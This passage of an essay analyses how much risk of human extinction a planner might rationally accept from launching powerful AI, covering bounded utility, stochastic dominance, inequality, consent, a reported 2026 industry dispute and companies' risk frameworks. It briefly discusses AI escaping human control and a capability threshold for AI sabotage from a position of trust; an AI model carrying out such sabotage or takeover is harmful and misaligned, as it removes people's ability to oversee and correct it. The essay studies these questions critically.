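| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A gamble that gives 0 years in state 1 and 5 years in each of the other states can be improved in two ways. Adding one year in every state gives B, while raising the 0 to 5 gives A. Someone who thinks a sure extra year always outweighs a 25% chance of a larger gain must prefer B to A. By the same reasoning, they must prefer C to B, D to C, and E to D. But A gives five years for certain and E gives only four, so A is better than E, and the preferences form a cycle.

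Nobody would treat a 25% shift as negligible, but the same construction works for any threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the cycle takes about a million steps. Each step resembles an AI launch that brings a sure benefit and adds a one-in-a-million risk of a much larger loss. Each launch seems worthwhile, but the whole series is certain to leave everyone worse off.

The proof assumes only that every outcome could be better, that a better outcome for certain beats a worse one for certain, and that preferences don't form cycles. Tarsney considers cycles a serious drawback, even though a person who ignored only shifts in probability below 10^(−15) would need at least 10^15 steps to complete one. Cibinel had already argued that ignoring small probabilities can avoid fanaticism only by allowing cycles.

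Expected utility maximizers can avoid the cycle if their utility reaches its ceiling instead of only approaching it. For instance, every world at least as good as one with a trillion long, happy lives might have the same utility. Tarsney finds this implausible because further improvements to such a world would then not matter in risky choices.

Tarsney's own answer is permissivism, the view that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. One permitted option is to have no preference between some prospects and then treat each choice as binding. A person who starts with A might trade it for B, then C, then D. They have now chosen D over A, and they know that A is better than E, so they refuse to trade D for E. They can pass up tiny reductions in risk for a long time without ending up with a sure loss.

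In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney permits maximizing any bounded utility function that rises with value. A planner whose ceiling allows a 14% risk of extinction and one whose ceiling allows a 94% risk could therefore both be rational. Under permissivism, it is unreasonable to accuse either planner of incoherence, but this doesn't settle which of them should decide for everyone else.

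### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Someone who finds all these arguments inconclusive might be 99% confident that value is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even the remaining 1% of doubt makes an expected utility maximizer fanatical.

They assume that the person's preferences, and each theory the person takes seriously, rank prospects by expected utility. They also assume a Pareto principle for theories: if every theory considers A at least as good as B, and one considers it better, the person prefers A. Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people, then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight for each. If one of these functions is unbounded above, so is the sum.

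How much this affects decisions about AI depends on which unbounded theory the planner gives some weight to. Suppose a planner gives 99% of the weight to the γ = 2 function and 1% to the logarithm. For a million-fold rise in consumption, the cutoff rises only from 14.3% to 15.8%. Suppose instead that the 1% goes to a theory on which utility is proportional to population, and that success would bring a thousand times as many people. The cutoff then rises to 91%, so that theory largely determines the planner's decision despite its 1% weight.

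Beckstead and Thomas mention two responses that avoid this result. Gustafsson and Torpman argue that people should follow the theory they consider most likely, which means rejecting the Pareto principle for theories. Weatherson denies that uncertainty about values creates any such special requirements. Beckstead and Thomas also acknowledge that their argument may be a reason not to use expected utility theory for uncertainty about values.

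*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares several rules for combining moral theories. It classes maximizing the average evaluation as fanatical, because a theory with 1% credence can control the decision if its evaluations are extreme enough. Choosing the option with the highest median evaluation avoids this completely. Using a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme evaluations before averaging, partly avoids it.

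The rules give different answers for a launch that has a 20% risk of causing extinction and otherwise raises the population a thousandfold. On the bounded theory, launching is worth at most 5.6 and declining is worth 6. On the population theory, launching is worth 4,800 and declining is worth 6. With 1% credence in the population theory, the planner launches if they use the average and declines if they use the median or a trimmed mean that drops 5% at each end. With 10% credence, the trimmed mean also favors launching, because some of the weight on the population theory's value for launching remains after trimming.

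The median avoids fanaticism by ignoring how much is at stake on minority views, even those with 49% credence. As confidence in the population theory passes 50%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction jumps from 14.3% to 99.9%.

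## Stochastic dominance when the rest of the world is uncertain

A planner who can't decide between a bounded and an unbounded theory could still act confidently if both ranked the same option higher. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. The dominant option then has higher expected utility under every increasing utility function, bounded or unbounded, and Buchak's risk-weighted theory also ranks it higher. If launching an AI dominated declining to launch it, the planner wouldn't need to settle whether utility is bounded.

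Considered alone, a launch that risks extinction never stochastically dominates a safe status quo, however large the reward. But in *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney argues that someone who cares about the total amount of value should also count value the choice doesn't affect, such as that of past lives and distant civilizations. Nobody knows how much of this background value there is, and if the uncertainty is great enough, the option with the higher expected value can become stochastically dominant.

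### Methuselah's box

Tarsney imagines that Methuselah is the only conscious being who will ever exist and has one choice to make. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and otherwise none. The gamble is worth 150 years in expectation, but Tarsney thinks Methuselah could reasonably choose either option.

Now suppose a magic box will add a random number of years to the result. A negative number cancels happy years and, if large enough, leaves him with unhappy ones. The number follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with a scale of 10,000 years.

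The safe option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, because the box can take them away. It now gives a 50.0% chance of at least 100 happy years, compared with 50.2% for the gamble. The gamble also has a better chance of reaching any other total, so it stochastically dominates the safe option.

This is because, for any target number of years, the 100 safe years make a difference only if the box leaves Methuselah less than 100 years short. The 1,500 years make a difference if it leaves him less than 1,500 years short. When the distribution is nearly flat over that range, this is up to 15 times as likely, so a 10% chance of the 1,500 years raises his chance of reaching the target by more than the safe years do.

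In general, let the safe option add s and let the risky one add V with probability q and otherwise nothing. Write B(x) for the probability that the background value is below x. Compared with adding nothing, the safe option raises the chance of a total of at least x by B(x) − B(x − s). The risky option raises it by q(B(x) − B(x − V)). The risky option dominates if its increase is at least as large for every x, and larger for some x. For a Laplace distribution with scale b, the hardest targets to satisfy are those at or below the center, and they require

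q ≥ (1 − e^(−s/b)) / (1 − e^(−V/b))

For Methuselah, this minimum is 7.1%, so a 10% chance is enough. A 10% chance would not be enough if the scale of the box were below about 1,600 years.

The next table uses s = 1. With V = 1,000, the risky option has the higher expected value whenever q is above 0.1%.

| Scale of the background, b | Lowest q for dominance, V = 1,000 | Lowest q for dominance, unlimited V |
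|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.105% | 0.01% |

As background uncertainty gets wider, stochastic dominance agrees more closely with expected value. But for any given background, there is a probability below which no prize is large enough to make the risky option dominant.

### What the argument requires

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that if one gamble has a higher expected value than another, some independent background makes the first dominate the second. That background could be specific to the pair of gambles. Tarsney's result is more useful for real choices because it shows that a wide class of backgrounds has this effect, once they are spread out enough.

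The result has four conditions. Total value must be the sum of the background value and the value of what the choice affects. The background value must be statistically independent of the choice and its results, and it must be widely spread compared with the stakes. Its tails must not thin too fast, meaning that the probability density can fall by no more than a fixed factor from one unit of value to the next.

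A coin flip that either saves two lives or causes one death shows how the last two conditions work together. Its expected gain is one life and its expected loss is half a life, a ratio of 2. The gamble dominates doing nothing if the density of the background never changes by more than a factor of 2 within any range of three lives. Stretching the background makes its density change more slowly, so the gamble meets this condition if the background is wide enough.

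When the stakes are small, modest background uncertainty is enough for stochastic dominance to nearly match expected value. Suppose a person is 95% confident that the background lies within a range of 1,000 lives, and an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Expected value favors the option if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and Tarsney calculates that dominance requires it to be above 25.2%. If the option could save 2,000 lives instead of two, expected value requires a chance of only 0.025%, but dominance requires 0.30%, about 12 times as much.

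Tarsney finds that a long shot with an astronomical prize dominates a sure option once its probability exceeds roughly the value of the sure option divided by the interquartile range of the background (the width of its middle half). He thinks this range is at least a billion lives, and perhaps far more. A donor who could save ten people for certain should then prefer to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe if the reduction is above about 1 in 100 million, provided that survival would lead to an astronomically valuable future. A reduction of 1 in 10^30 would dominate only if the background were much wider, so a person could reasonably save the ten people instead.

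Background uncertainty can also favor caution when expected values are equal. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) proves that if two gambles have the same mean but different variances, some independent background uncertainty makes the lower-variance gamble better for everyone who is risk-averse. Two launch plans could have equal expected value but different variances.

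### Staking everything people have

Tarsney's donor risks very little compared with the background. An AI launch risks the whole human world, so s becomes the value that extinction would destroy, V becomes the value of the world after a successful launch, and q becomes the chance of success, 1 − p. The formula gives the highest extinction risk p at which launching dominates declining.

| Scale of the background | V = 2s | V = 10s | V = 1,000s | Unlimited V |
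|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of s | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Equal to s | 26.9% | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 10 times s | 47.5% | 84.9% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 times s | 49.8% | 89.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Expected value alone | 50.0% | 90.0% | 99.9% | 100% |

For an unlimited prize, the limit on risk is e^(−s/b). At any lower risk, launching has higher expected utility under every increasing utility function of total value for which expected utility exists. At higher risks, the choice depends on the utility function.

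Declining can also become dominant if the prize is finite. With V = 2s and a background scale of 10s, launching dominates at any risk below 47.5% and declining dominates at any risk above 52.5%. The shape of the utility function affects the choice only when the risk is between those two levels.

The limit e^(−s/b) is the same as the ceiling for someone with exponential (CARA) utility and κ = 1/b. Launching is dominant when even the most cautious person possible would launch, meaning someone who wants only to avoid a universe whose total value falls below some terrible level. With a Laplace background, the chance of falling below that level shrinks in proportion to e^(−x/b), where x is the value that the choice adds, so this person ranks options just as the exponential function does.

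Exponential utility made the cutoff independent of a distant galaxy's known population, but it doesn't work with a background this uncertain. If κ is 1/b or more, the possible bad totals are so extreme that every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, so comparing expected utilities gives no reason to decline.

However, the argument doesn't affect limits on value itself. If γ = 2 describes how good consumption is, and the population stays the same, infinite consumption makes the world only one-sixth better than today's, so V can't exceed 7s/6. Launching then dominates only at risks below 14.3%, however wide the background uncertainty is. Background uncertainty therefore gives people a reason to accept larger risks if they think value is unlimited and refuse those risks because they dislike gambling, but not if they think value soon levels off as consumption grows.

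### How uncertain the background is

For a Laplace distribution, the limit for an unlimited prize can also be written as 4^(−s/R), where R is the interquartile range. This limit depends heavily on whose lives s includes. If extinction would take half a life from each of today's eight billion people, s is four billion lives. If humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years at its present size, s is about 10 trillion.

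| Interquartile range, in lives | Limit if s is 4 billion | Limit if s is 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.4% | almost 0% |
| 100 billion | 94.6% | almost 0% |
| 10 trillion | 99.9% | 25% |
| 1,000 trillion | over 99.9% | 98.6% |

Tarsney's minimum of a billion lives is enough to settle many decisions about charity but is almost no help to a planner deciding whether to risk extinction. The more the planner cares about future generations, the wider the background uncertainty must be before launching dominates.

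The uncertainty about the rest of the world could easily be wider. About 100 billion humans have lived, and the number of past vertebrates is probably above 10^21. Nobody knows whether those animals' lives were good or bad on balance. Even if each counted for only a millionth of a human life, this uncertainty could span about 1,000 trillion human lives. Tarsney adds that cosmologists know of no upper limit to the size of the universe, and that the number of inhabited planets is also very uncertain.

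If all this counts, every increasing utility function could favor a launch with a 98% risk of extinction, given a large enough prize. Many people would take that as proof that a premise is false. Tarsney answers worries of this kind by arguing that the case for dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about long shots, so if a strange gamble is dominant, we have a good reason to take it. That is a fair defense of dominance, but the other premises have less support.

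One can deny that the distant past and remote planets should count. Tarsney replies that even people who care only about their own village face background uncertainty that is large compared with the stakes of most of their decisions. An extinction gamble is different because it puts nearly everything they care about at stake. Even for someone who cares about everyone alive now or in the future, but nothing else, the launch affects nearly all of those people, so almost no background uncertainty is left.

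Counting past humans is enough to change this. Suppose the middle half of a person's estimates of the average past life runs from 20% to 80% as good as a typical life today. Across 100 billion people, that range equals the value of 60 billion typical lives today, and if only today's people are at stake, the limit on the risk for an unlimited prize is 91%. So uncertainty about how good past lives were could help to justify an enormous risk to everyone alive. Wilkinson uses a similar conclusion about ancient Egypt against opponents of fanaticism, but here it follows for anyone who accepts dominance and adds up value across history.

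### When the background isn't independent

A superintelligence might settle other galaxies, whether or not it had killed everyone on Earth. What happens in those galaxies would then be among the results of launching it, and couldn't count as background. Only the past and regions too far away for anything from Earth to reach would clearly still count.

The outcome of a launch may also be evidence about places it can't affect. If controlling a superintelligence is extremely hard, other civilizations have probably failed at it too, and the universe may contain less value than we hoped. Launches would then tend to fail in the worlds that are already worst.

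In an extreme case, a launch might cause extinction exactly when the background is in its worst 10%. Launching would then make each of those worlds worse by s, which raises the chance of the lowest totals, so it can't dominate at any spread or for any prize. A weaker correlation needn't rule out dominance, but the formula no longer applies.

Uncertainty about which beings matter also links the prize to the background. A successful launch and distant civilizations could both be worth far more if digital minds are conscious, so a planner can't treat the two values as independent while that question is unanswered.

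### Thinner and heavier tails

A normal distribution fails the tail condition because its density falls proportionally faster and faster far from the center. So with a normal background, however wide, a gamble that might add nothing never strictly dominates a sure gain, though it can come very close. With s = 1, V = 1,000 and a background standard deviation of 1,000, a 0.52% chance of the prize is at least as likely as the sure gain to reach any given total, except totals more than five standard deviations below the mean. Totals that low have a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million, so a planner would have to care enormously about those worlds to prefer the sure gain.

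Strict dominance is also impossible if the background has a definite worst case, because extinction would make that case worse than declining would. Tarsney replies that we shouldn't be certain of any such limit.

Tarsney gives several reasons to expect heavy enough tails. To have a thin-tailed distribution, a person must be very confident that the universe contains one enormous amount of value rather than a very slightly larger one, although no evidence distinguishes the two. A standard prior for the size of a finite universe also has a very heavy tail, since the probability of a volume V falls only as V^(−5/3). And if a person gives any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution, their overall distribution has heavy tails too.

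That last reason doesn't make the background wide. Suppose a planner is 99% confident in a Laplace background with a scale of 0.1 times s and gives 1% credence to one with a scale of 1,000 times s. The overall tails are heavy enough, but launching for an unlimited prize dominates only at risks below about 0.6%. If the planner were certain of the wide background, the limit would be 99.9%, so a small credence in a vast universe isn't enough to determine the decision.

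Once the tails are heavy enough, making them heavier has little effect when the stakes are small, but it matters when the stakes are large. The table considers an unlimited prize and compares the Laplace distribution with the Cauchy distribution, which has the same interquartile range but much heavier tails.

| Value at stake | Limit with Laplace tails | Limit with Cauchy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the interquartile range | 98.6% | 98.6% |
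| Equal to the range | 25% | 29% |
| 5 times the range | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Tarsney also compares the two distributions when they have the same 95% range. The Cauchy distribution must then be narrower in the middle, which makes dominance harder to achieve. In the example with 2,000 lives, the required chance of success rises from 0.30% to 0.95%. Heavier tails therefore favor launching only if the middle of the distribution stays just as wide.

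If the uncertainty has tails as heavy as a Cauchy distribution's, the expected total value of the universe is undefined. Stochastic dominance can still rank launching above declining in such cases, but it conflicts with other principles when gambles have infinitely many outcomes.

### Totals, differences and averages

Some people care more about the difference they make than about how good the universe is overall. The background is the same whatever they choose, so it cancels out, leaving the original gamble, in which launching never dominates. Tarsney rejects this outlook in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, arguing that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out. A voter, for example, should think of a vote as slightly raising a candidate's existing chance of winning, rather than focusing on the tiny chance of casting the decisive vote.

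This is convincing for a donor choosing between charities, but a developer might have a special responsibility not to kill people, whatever is happening elsewhere. Tarsney allows for such considerations by including them in the value of the option. A strong duty not to risk everyone's lives makes s larger, and launching dominates only if the background uncertainty is wide compared with s. If the duty is absolute, no amount of background uncertainty can make launching dominant.

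Methuselah's case is persuasive partly because the box changes his own life, so he experiences the total value himself, whereas nobody experiences the total value of the universe. A person could accept the gamble if they were Methuselah and still deny that happy lives on a distant planet make up for the loss of everyone on Earth.

Average utilitarians reject totals altogether, but they can't ignore the rest of the universe either. Suppose N distant lives have an average wellbeing of a, and n human lives have an average of w. The overall average is

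a + n(w − a)/(N + n)

If N is much larger than n, each human life contributes roughly in proportion to w − a. The average view then behaves like an additive view in which a life counts as good only if it is better than the average life elsewhere. If most lives elsewhere are better than ours, human extinction would count as an improvement.

Average utilitarianism also has a problem with tiny probabilities. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Tarsney's *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* shows that the view's advice can depend almost entirely on the tiny chance that the person choosing is the only conscious being in the world. Their choices would affect the average most in that case, because there would be no background population to dilute the effect.

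## Whose attitude to risk should count

Jones's and Bostrom's planners each use a single utility function to choose for everyone. In reality, a few companies are taking the gamble, and the eight billion people who share the risk differ in wealth, age, health and what they stand to gain. Because of these differences, two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to launch.

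### Rich and poor

Jones points out that people with low consumption should be more willing to gamble their lives for much higher living standards, and rich or very risk-averse people less willing. The table uses his utility functions to show the highest extinction risk that people at different levels of consumption would accept for a tenfold rise in their own consumption.

| Consumption per year | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
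|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 33.3% | 54.5% |
| $20,000 | 30.3% | 26.5% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| $400,000 | 21.7% | 1.3% |
| $4 million | 17.8% | 0.1% |

With γ = 2, people also disagree about how long to run a dangerous AI. If it brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the average American wants to run it for 4.5 years. Someone with half the average consumption wants to run it for 11.5 years, which carries a total extinction risk of 11%. Anyone who consumes more than about $63,000 a year doesn't want to run it at all.

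The top row deserves little trust because, under the γ = 2 function, life on less than $5,700 a year is worse than death. The pattern also depends on γ being at least 1. The studies that Lashkari cites imply values between 0.3 and 0.8, and in that range richer people accept more risk. With γ = 0.5, the cutoff for a tenfold rise is 30% at $10,000 a year, 42% at $40,000 and 57% at $400,000.

This reversal happens because a tenfold rise gives a rich person far more dollars than a poor one. If a launch instead brought everyone up to the same level, say $400,000 a year, the poorest would accept the most risk at any value of γ, because they would have the least to lose and the most to gain.

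### Old and young

Bostrom finds a similar conflict between people with different life expectancies. If the choice is now or never and success brings 1,400 years of life, almost everyone should accept a very high risk. The conflict appears when society can instead wait for the risk to fall.

Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year, nobody discounts the future and the prize is unlimited. By Bostrom's formula, a person with 60 years left should want an immediate launch only if the risk is below 14%. The limit rises to 19% for a person with 40 years left, 49% with 10 years left and 83% with two.

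At a risk of 30%, the person with 40 years left wants to wait about four years. About a third of the people with a life expectancy of 10 years would die during that wait. Delay makes the young safer at the expense of the old and sick.

People's stated preferences may not follow these calculations. Bostrom mentions concern for younger or older relatives, and that some people may want an early launch for glory, profit or influence.

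### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, more to gain and less time to wait. He cites evidence that average remaining life expectancy is lower in poor countries than in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

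Whether old people count as badly off depends on the measure used. They have fewer years left than the young, but they have already lived more. Bostrom rejects years already lived as the measure. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom finds total lifespan more plausible, and on that measure the two have equal claims.

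That measure can also support caution, if priority depends on how people's lives actually turn out. A child who dies at 10 in an AI catastrophe has one of the shortest lives. Suppose the child would otherwise live to 70, and a successful launch would add 20 years. If every year counts equally, the child's cutoff is 25%. The cutoff falls to 18% if the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, so that each added year counts for more in a shorter life. For an 80-year-old who would otherwise live to 90, it falls only from 67% to 65%. Bostrom argues for speed by giving priority to people who are badly off without a launch, but his argument is weaker if the victims of a failed launch get priority too.

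### Who receives the gains

The case for giving the poor priority also assumes that they will share in the reward. Bostrom leaves this question aside, though he mentions that the leading country and participants in a successful launch might gain more than others. Someone who lives on $20,000 a year and has γ = 2 would accept a risk of up to 26.5% for a tenfold rise in consumption. If most of the wealth goes to shareholders and this person's consumption rises by only 10%, the cutoff falls to 3.5%.

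A planner who adds up utilities can approve such a launch anyway. Suppose everyone now has a utility of 6 and the risk of extinction is 10%. With logarithmic utility, the planner launches if a tenth of the population will become about 800 times richer, even if everyone else gains nothing. With γ = 2, no one can gain more than one unit of utility, so the planner launches only if at least two-thirds of the population gain. A ceiling on each person's utility therefore limits how much risk to everyone a minority's gains can justify.

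### Consent

People's attitudes can also be combined without adding up utilities. If the five people in the γ = 2 column of the first table voted on a launch, a majority would accept a risk of up to 13%. A rule that required all five to agree would limit the risk to 0.1%. If any of them could launch alone, the limit would be 54.5%, the highest risk that any of the five would accept.

AI development is closest to the last of these, since several companies can build powerful systems and none needs the public's agreement. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticizes a plan he attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander. Under this plan, the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to openly seeking dominance, because in both cases a small group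 decides that it is the good side and is entitled to take the risk for everyone.

A risk can also fall below a person's cutoff without that person having consented to it. A patient who would accept a 30% risk of dying in surgery can still object to a surgeon who operates at a 5% risk without asking. But unanimous consent is impossible among eight billion people, even for a ban, since someone with two years to live may strongly object to waiting. A vote would settle which risks society takes, but it would not make them acceptable to the people who lost the vote. It would at least stop the developer most willing to take risks from deciding alone.

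### Staking the Earth at 51 to 49

The best-known statement of a bold attitude to risking everyone's lives came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

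Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried never gave a plain yes. He first asked whether the two Earths were in separate universes, because otherwise people from the first might eventually have settled the second, and copying Earth wouldn't double the value. Cowen told him to assume that the value doubled, and Bankman-Fried agreed to consider the pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

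Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after ten rounds the expected number is 1.02^10, or 1.22. The chance that anything is left is 0.51^10, or 0.12%, in which case there are 1,024 Earths.

A risk-neutral player has no good time to stop. One more round always raises the expected value, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

A player whose utility has a ceiling will eventually stop, but perhaps not soon. Suppose the utility of N Earths is N/(N + 1,000), which has a ceiling about 1,000 times the utility of one Earth. A player with this function accepts five rounds and has a 3.5% chance of surviving them all. A player with the unbounded function 6 + ln N refuses the first round, because going from one Earth to two justifies a risk of at most 10.4% under that function.

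FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which had presented him as a positive example on its podcast, added a note that it no longer endorsed that portrayal. He had taken risks with other people's money without their consent, and a calculation of total expected value doesn't require that consent. His answer to Cowen doesn't prove, however, that risk neutrality led him to commit fraud.

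### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

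Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also defended the company, saying it was "trying its best". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people wondered why companies were racing to build something their own staff feared.

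In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which values wellbeing equally whoever has it. If AIs can be conscious, they might enjoy far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources, and there could be vastly more of them. Total wellbeing might then be highest in a world with few humans or none. Hendrycks argues that some of these people might risk human extinction rather than give up such a future, though he concedes that perhaps none of those he names would endorse extinction.

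This charge involves a different gamble from those considered so far, in which extinction forfeits the reward. If happy AIs outlive us, a utilitarian may think much of the reward is still gained even if every human dies. A ceiling on utility doesn't prevent this. Suppose the present has a utility of 6, the ceiling is 7 and a world of happy AIs without humans is worth 6.9. A planner who is sure that a launch would lead to a utility of at least 6.9 should launch even if it is certain to cause human extinction. To avoid this conclusion, the planner has to deny that AI lives can replace human ones, or doubt that the AIs would be happy.

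Effective altruists who replied to the essay mostly took the second course. They argued that an AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have and would have no reason to fill the galaxy with happy minds, so a utilitarian has a strong reason to prevent such a takeover. They also pointed out that their movement has long treated human extinction as one of the worst possible outcomes. Others criticized Eigenism, Hendrycks's preferred alternative, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of people one is more closely connected to. They worried that it could justify favoring one's own nation or race.

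The reply about uncontrolled AI is good, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. A utilitarian who became confident that an AI was conscious and benevolent would have much less reason to keep humans in charge. Williams (2026) renewed this criticism in November in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that effective altruism is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

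### Stated reasons and inferred motives

Hendrycks gives better evidence that utilitarian ideas are common around AI companies than that they drive the companies' decisions. He cites the careers, friendships and marriages that link Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism. He also cites an estimate by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Two of the writers he quotes in favor of rule by AI have worked at Forethought, a think tank, and one of them was comparing this with rule by a single human.

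Company leaders usually give another reason for going ahead. Nate Soares, a prominent critic of the companies who writes online as So8res, summarizes it in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) as the claim that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. This argument doesn't depend on how large the benefits are, because launching before a more dangerous rival can be better under any utility function. Soares replies that anyone who relies on this excuse also has a duty to do everything possible to change the situation.

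Some powerful people in technology have welcomed the idea of AI successors. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, quotes Elon Musk's post that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader", meaning humanity. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Torres infers that Musk now shares Page's view, but the post doesn't mention killing anyone or what risk would be acceptable. Sam Altman came closer to weighing benefits against risk in 2015, when he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime, though that sounds more like a joke than a considered limit on acceptable risk.

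The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that people build AI because they believe someone else will do it anyway, because they want money and, in some cases, because they want AI to replace humanity (openparliament.ca). All three motives may play a part, but we can't tell from public statements how much each matters. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the leaders' warnings are sincere, since many of them gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. If so, they believe the risk is large, but that doesn't explain why they accept it.

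### When everyone dies together

Jones's planner is indifferent between a 10% risk of extinction and the certain death of 10% of people, although many people are not. The mathematician Timothy Gowers counts expected lives in the same way in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. On this count, the reduction is exactly as good as saving that many people for certain.

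Future generations are the clearest reason to think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10% of people. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years at its present size. If 10% of people die and the population soon recovers, the loss is about four life-years per person alive today. The expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction is about 10,000 life-years per person, or 2,500 times as many.

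A ceiling on the total value of the world gives another reason, even if the future doesn't count. If that value is N/(N + 10), where N is the number of happy lives in billions, a planner starting with 10 billion lives considers a 10% risk of extinction as bad as the certain death of 18% of the population. Jones's planner has no such preference, even with γ = 2, because the ceiling applies only to each person's utility.

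Grief, however, counts against the option in which 10% of people die at random. Someone with 20 close friends and relatives would have an 88% chance of losing at least one of them, whereas extinction would leave nobody to grieve. A person who cared only about the experiences of people alive today might therefore prefer the 10% risk of extinction. Most people's instinct is the opposite, which suggests that they also care about something else, such as children not yet born or the survival of what humanity has made.

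### What surveys reveal

Surveys could show how much risk people would accept, but most measure how much risk they expect. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half put the risk of human extinction from AI, or of an equally lasting and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. Someone who gives this answer might consider a 10% risk unacceptable or well worth taking.

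Expectations also depend a lot on how the question is worded. In one American poll, an estimated 66% of the public thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". When the same researchers later asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the average answer was 26%, though the answers were heavily skewed.

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, comes closer to measuring acceptable risk. He reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards, while expert assessments put current AI development at 4,000 times the risk those standards allow. But people who expect AI to be as safe as flying might still accept a larger risk in return for a much longer life.

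In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing human-level AI. Most respondents therefore wanted some limit on risk, but each could decide what "acceptable" meant.

To measure a cutoff, a survey would have to specify the reward, who would receive it, whether everyone would die if the launch failed, and what would happen without a launch. The last of these can matter most. In Bostrom's model, being able to wait while the risk falls by 10% a year lowers the limit from 97% to 19%.

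## What this implies for AI companies' risk thresholds

The companies that build the most powerful AI systems have written frameworks for deciding how much risk to accept. These frameworks set risk thresholds, which are levels of risk or dangerous capability at which a developer commits to add safeguards or stop. The main frameworks describe what a dangerous model could do, but none sets a maximum probability of extinction. People inside each company judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

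### What the frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds. A model crosses one if it can:

- give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons
- replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- carry out sabotage, from a position of trust, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
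- automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plans and a more demanding standard that it recommends for the whole industry. Under that standard, a developer needs a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic gives no figure for how strong the argument must be.

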